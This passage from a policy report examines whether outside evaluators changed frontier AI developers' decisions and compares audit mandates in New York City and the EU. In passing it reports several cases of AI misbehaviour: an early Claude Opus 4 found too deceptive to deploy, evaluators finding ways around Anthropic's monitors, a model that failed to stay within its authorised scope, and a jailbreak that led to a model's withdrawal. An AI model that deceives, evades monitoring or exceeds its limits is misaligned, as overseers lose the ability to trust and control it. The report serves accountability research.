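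Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for threats from people and models, and assess alignment more systematically. It also describes stricter measures that it says the whole industry should take, but says it can't commit to taking them alone.

On 30 November Anthropic announced more concrete steps, including a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei recommends that the industry wait 60 to 90 days. He said Anthropic might extend its own wait over time.

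Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety and security by then. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The delay is substantial because Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart.

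The 14-day wait addresses the danger METR had described, in which better models speed up the creation of even better ones. But Amodei had called for a slower pace in September, before METR finished its work. On the day METR published, Sam McCandlish said in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced that Anthropic would soon announce "new steps" on safety and security, so some of the plans were probably already under way. METR's private findings might have contributed to them, but the published report can't have been their only cause.

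Amodei said that no safety incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the training delay, and that Anthropic had acted "proactively". METR's embedded staff are well placed to check whether the company keeps to the new 14-day waiting period. They could look at which models researchers used during each period and publish any exceptions.

### Releases that didn't go ahead

Apollo Research may have come closer than any other outside evaluator to stopping a release by persuasion. In 2025 it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much deception that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. Anthropic released a later version that it said had improved. But the company had seen similar behaviour in its own tests, and developers don't normally sell unfinished models, so it isn't clear that Apollo prevented anything. METR later asked how Anthropic had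 dealt with a "deceptive AI" persona in early versions of the model, and received some evidence.

A company can respond to a worrying result without holding a model back. The UK AI Security Institute saw GPT-6 Astra carry out attacks in simulation with OpenAI's hacking filters off, and OpenAI released the model with them on. That may have been a reasonable way to reduce the risk of misuse, but it doesn't show that the institute's finding changed OpenAI's plans, because OpenAI might have used the filters anyway.

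The government forced the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after a tip from another company, not an evaluator, so this case doesn't show a company acting on an evaluator's findings either.

The clearest case of a developer stopping its own release is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October 2026 but shelved it, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. The decision was OpenAI's to make, and the reported reason was that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in the company's internal tests. Outside evaluators may have helped in ways the press didn't report. A month earlier, METR and Redwood Research had described a serious case of agents exceeding their limits.

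It is encouraging that a developer gave up a launch for safety, but the case is less encouraging about outside evaluation. The public learned of the problem from a newspaper, and no outsider has published an account of how serious the danger was or whether a later version fixes it.

An earlier Anthropic policy committed the company to halting development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. Shapero (2026) reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* that Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

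That argument may be correct, but the change leaves evaluators with less influence. Under the old pledge, an evaluator who found that a model had become too capable for Anthropic's safeguards could tell the company to keep its word, whereas now the evaluator can only try to persuade it. Anthropic's delay in November shows that a company can hold back without a pledge, and that the company decides when and for how long.

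The lack of delayed releases doesn't mean that companies have ignored warnings. In each of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low. In the reviews from October 2025 to May 2026, it never labeled an issue "critical", meaning serious enough to make it reject a report's main conclusion. Nobody has yet seen how Anthropic would respond if METR raised a critical issue a week before a launch.

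### The outcomes compared

| Case | What the outsider found | What the company did | Outside check on the response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Apollo: too deceptive to deploy | Released a later version | Partial; METR saw some evidence |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | 22 recommendations on tests | Acted on 11 before release | OpenAI's own count |
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | METR questioned a claim about training | Investigated and corrected the report | METR reviewed the final draft |
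| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | METR found weak arguments and tests | Revised the report; main disagreements remained | METR reviewed the revised draft |
| Anthropic's monitors, March 2026 | METR found ways around them | Patched some | No published retest found |
| February risk report, May 2026 | METR found the evidence inadequate | Expected to correct its account of a survey | METR anticipated the changes |
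| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Another company found a jailbreak | Withdrew the model under government order, then added safeguards | CAISI tested the safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | None reported; OpenAI's own tests found the problem | Shelved the release | None reported |
| Pace of research, November 2026 | METR found it had roughly doubled | Declared its threshold met; delayed training; added a 14-day wait | None published yet |

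Companies made the biggest changes where they found the problem themselves, already had other reasons to act, or had no choice. The changes that are easiest to credit to evaluators are mostly corrections to documents. This might be because companies resist advice that is expensive to follow, or because evaluators usually start after the expensive decisions have been made, as when a review begins two months after a launch.

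### What would count as proof

Showing that a finding changed a company's decision requires knowing what the company had planned before it heard the finding. Before an evaluator reports, the company could give a third party a short statement of its intended release date, its safeguards and its own estimate of the risk. After reading the report, the company would record any changes and its reasons, and the evaluator would check that the changes were real.

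Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 March with monitors on 10% of its agents' sessions. On 20 February, an evaluator reports that the model can evade those monitors. The developer then postpones the release to 20 March, extends monitoring to every session, and lets the evaluator attack the new monitors before launch. That would be strong evidence that the evaluation influenced the developer, particularly if the developer's own tests had rated the original monitors adequate. If the developer had already decided on the later date because its chips were late, its original statement of the release plan would show that too.

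A single case could still mislead, because a company might publicise the one finding it acted on. Evaluators could therefore list all their recommendations, with a deadline for the company to respond, and later report which it had carried out, rejected or ignored. They should report the expensive recommendations separately, because a company that accepted 18 of 20 might have made 18 wording changes and refused the only two that would have delayed a launch.

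Such a record would miss some influence. A company might fix a fault because it knows an evaluator is coming, and the evaluator would then have nothing to report. Developers could record some of this influence by logging the faults they fix in the weeks before a review. If fixes rose sharply before each outside review but not before internal ones, the outside evaluators would deserve some of the credit.

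## What happened where outside audits became compulsory

People who want a law requiring outside audits expect companies to take evaluators more seriously once they must admit them. No US law has yet compelled a frontier developer to undergo an outside audit, but other businesses have had to. New York City has enforced an audit law for hiring software since July 2023, and the largest online platforms in the European Union published their first compulsory audits in late 2024. The hiring law failed on nearly everything that researchers could check. The platform auditors found many faults with the companies that paid them, but seemed reluctant to tackle the hardest questions.

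### What New York City's hiring audit measures

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that uses machine learning or statistics to help employers screen applicants or choose whom to promote. An employer can use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool.

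The auditor's main job is to calculate "impact ratios". *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. The law requires ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these, but not for age or disability. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group.

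Local Law 144 has no pass mark. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms that employers don't have to act on a bad result. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might be breaking other laws against discrimination. The city relied on publicity, in the hope that applicants would avoid biased tools and employers would buy fairer ones.

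### Employers decide whether the law applies

A tool falls under the law only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, which means that the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore buy the same software and only one would need an audit. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked with the law and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt.

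For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as if they were looking for a job. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Some of those employers may well have been right. An outsider can't see how much weight a manager gives to a score, so a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Nobody outside the companies therefore knows how many employers the law covers, so nobody can calculate what share of them obey it.

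The law had been in force for only a few months when the students searched, but audits were still scarce later. By early November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Almost all Fortune 500 companies use software to manage job applications, though much of it may fall outside the law.

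### What the published audits left out

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the first study were below 0.8, but the published audits may not be typical. Auditors told researchers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. A company's lawyers might recommend withholding an audit because the fine for a violation that lasts all year is at most $547,500, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone win a much more expensive discrimination case.

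Companies did publish some unfavourable figures. In the larger sample, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. But 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and missing data can change the results a lot. Suppose another 50 people had applied in the earlier example without giving their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it would have advanced 40 of 150 women, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If the tool instead advanced all 50 women, the ratio would rise to 1.2.

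Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that reported how much information was missing. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The worst case is unlikely because it assigns every unidentified applicant to one group. When the researchers assumed that those applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%.

The audits that used invented data were worse. City rules allow an auditor to use "test data" when there isn't enough real data, and set no requirements for its quality. About 16% of the reports used test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, and another report used data in which every group had the same selection rate, so neither audit could show how the tool treated real applicants.

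Auditors also had trouble getting real data. The law puts the duty on employers, but the software's vendor often holds the data and runs the model. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the city's rules leave auditors to work out how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. If the employer or vendor refuses a request for data, no rule entitles the auditor to it.

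### The city's own checks

The New York State Comptroller reviewed how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also found that 75% of their test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department.

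Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits, add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. They also report that the department took its 32 companies from researchers' lists of employers with published audits. Those lists left out employers that had published nothing, which were more likely to be breaking the law.

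In June 2025 the department's commissioner told the city council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She also said it had received few complaints. The low number isn't very reassuring, because applicants usually can't tell whether software rejected them, and those who suspect it may not get through on the phone.

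After the review, the department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violators beyond those named in complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the comptroller had found. It has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). The new staff could judge the quality of an audit much better, but employers will still decide whether they need an audit.

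### Europe's audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is a much stronger mandate. It requires yearly outside audits of platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026). The European Commission, the EU's executive, names the services that qualify, so a platform can't exempt itself. Platforms must give their auditors access to relevant data and premises, and the Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act. The Commission's *Q&A on risk assessment reports, audit reports and audit implementation reports* says that platforms must publish the audits and their responses.

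Nineteen services published audits in the first round. KPMG, an accounting firm that does this kind of work, counted negative reports for 18 of them, meaning the auditor found at least some failure to comply. This is evidence against the prediction that auditors who depend on their clients will approve everything. But failing one obligation can be enough for a negative report, so the count doesn't show how serious the failures were.

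KPMG found that 17 of the 19 reports used ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than financial audits. The standard covers how to gather evidence and reach a conclusion, but it doesn't define a safe recommendation algorithm. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) argues that auditors left unjustified gaps, seemed unwilling to interpret the law, and did little to assess systemic risks (harms to society at large), especially from the systems that recommend content. It also notes that platforms had set some of the benchmarks for their own compliance.

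The auditors were most cautious where the Commission already suspected a violation. It was investigating seven of the services, and their auditors declined to give an opinion on some of the obligations involved. For two services, they gave no overall opinion. An auditor has a sensible reason not to contradict a regulator during a case, but the public then loses an independent view of the most doubtful practices. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) also found that auditors had significant difficulty verifying the data that platforms publish about themselves.

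*5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments*, published by Tech Policy Press, is more favourable, calling the first reports the most comprehensive and independent analysis of these platforms so far. Both views can be true, because outsiders had seen very little before.

The social network X provides the best evidence on what happens to a strict auditor. FTI Consulting gave X relatively critical opinions in the first round, including on matters the Commission was investigating. X then hired BDO for the next audit, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). The law didn't stop X from replacing an auditor that had criticised it, although companies also change auditors for ordinary reasons, and the change doesn't show that BDO was lenient. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, in a case it had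 opened two years earlier, before any of these audits existed.

The audits' effect on how platforms behave is harder to judge. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* compared two rounds of the platforms' own risk assessments and found no substantive progress in how they dealt with risks to elections and public debate. Audits could still have improved other areas, such as complaint handling, where compliance is easier to check.

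### Europe's rules for frontier models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but as CSIS notes, the text doesn't require a third party to do so. The requirement to use a third party is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

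A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests, with two exceptions. It can skip outside evaluation if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already gone through the full assessment. It can also skip it if it searched early enough, for instance with a public call for applicants, and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

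Both exceptions are reasonable, since repeating every test on a slightly changed model would waste scarce experts' time. But the developer is the first to judge whether either one applies. It could compare its new model with a convenient older one, or offer terms that the best evaluators would refuse. The Code limits this by requiring the developer to justify the omission in its report to the Commission's AI Office.

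Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and obtain access to the model and its source code for the evaluation. It can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the EU market, and fine it up to 3% of its yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to $600 million, compared with a maximum of $3 million per violation under the New York and Illinois laws. These powers are four months old, so it is too early to tell whether they make developers choose stricter evaluators.

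### The objection that companies will do the minimum

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology doubts that legal duties produce good evaluations. In guidelines for policymakers, he and his colleagues concluded that organisations are more likely to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to comply with a law. He told Jefferson Public Radio that this can make it "harder for assessors to get the buy-in they need" for deeper changes. A researcher who sees the evaluator as a legal formality may answer its questions accurately but not volunteer any other information.

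California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan worries more about voluntary testing that a company does only to reassure the public. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent such testing.

Local Law 144 closely fits O'Shaughnessy's description, but it doesn't refute Bauer-Kahan, because its requirements weren't strong. An employer could satisfy the law with a table of ratios, so many that complied produced little else. The platform audits support her more, since a demanding law led auditors to criticise nearly every company they examined. They also support O'Shaughnessy, because the auditors were better at checking defined duties than at judging whether a platform was dangerous.

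The two are also thinking of different companies. A legal minimum is an improvement at a developer that would otherwise admit no evaluators, but managers at a developer that already gives them deep access may come to see the cheaper legal audit as enough. Neither New York's employers nor Europe's platforms are known to have had an arrangement like METR's at Anthropic, so their experience can't show how often this would happen. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring developers to disclose any cut in an evaluator's access and the reason for it.

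### Four features that made a difference

The European mandates have several features that New York's lacks.

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides whether it applies | Each employer | The Commission, from user numbers | The Act covers the most capable models; developers choose whether to sign the Code |
| Standard for the audit | Set calculations with no pass mark | The Act's duties, with some benchmarks set by platforms | Risk limits that developers set themselves |
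| Evaluator's access | Not specified | Platform must provide data and premises | Signatory must provide adequate access |
| Official check | City review found 1 problem where the state found 17 | Commission can investigate and fine | Commission can test the model itself |

Clear scope is the most basic feature of an audit mandate, because a regulator can't punish a company for skipping an audit unless it knows the company was required to have one. A standard matters next, and the two mandates show that it needs both a method and a pass mark. New York prescribed a calculation but didn't define an acceptable result, and some of the EU's duties were so general that auditors avoided judging whether companies had met them.

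Auditors seem to need guaranteed access, but access alone is not enough. Europe's auditors had a right to the platforms' data and still struggled to verify some of it. Enforcement may matter most. In the Gujarat experiment, engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements, and the auditors became far more truthful. In New York, nobody with the power to impose a fine looked closely at the audits, so an auditor who used random numbers faced little risk of a penalty.

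Three or four cases can't show how much each feature contributes. Europe's regulator also has far more money and can impose larger penalties than a city department, so it might have got better audits even under a badly written law.

### How well the comparison fits frontier AI

Frontier AI is easier to regulate than hiring software in one respect, because a regulator can identify every company involved. Local Law 144 potentially covers thousands of employers, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. A developer could still dispute how much computing it had used, but an official with a right to its records could check.

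Frontier models are harder to audit in other respects. A second auditor with the same applicant data can recalculate an impact ratio in an afternoon, but there is no equivalent way to check a judgement about whether a model would deceive its developer. Missing data is also a bigger problem, because a developer doesn't know how many incidents its monitors missed, whereas an employer can count the applicants who left a box blank.

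Large platforms are a closer match for frontier AI developers because they too are few, rich and technically complicated, and the laws governing them also cover vague risks to society. If frontier auditors behave like platform auditors, they will report missed deadlines and undocumented procedures fairly reliably but say much less about whether a model is too dangerous to release. Yearly audits would also suit AI less well, since a developer may replace its model several times between them.

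The enforcer of a frontier AI law would therefore need to check the auditor's work more than its conclusions. It could check whether the auditor ran the tests it described, counted the runs in which a model cheated, and saw all the records it asked for. Illinois could try this when its compulsory audits begin in 2028, although it would need money for experts and the right to see unredacted files. With about five developers to cover, the state could hire a second team each year to repeat part of one audit, chosen at random after the auditors had signed their reports.
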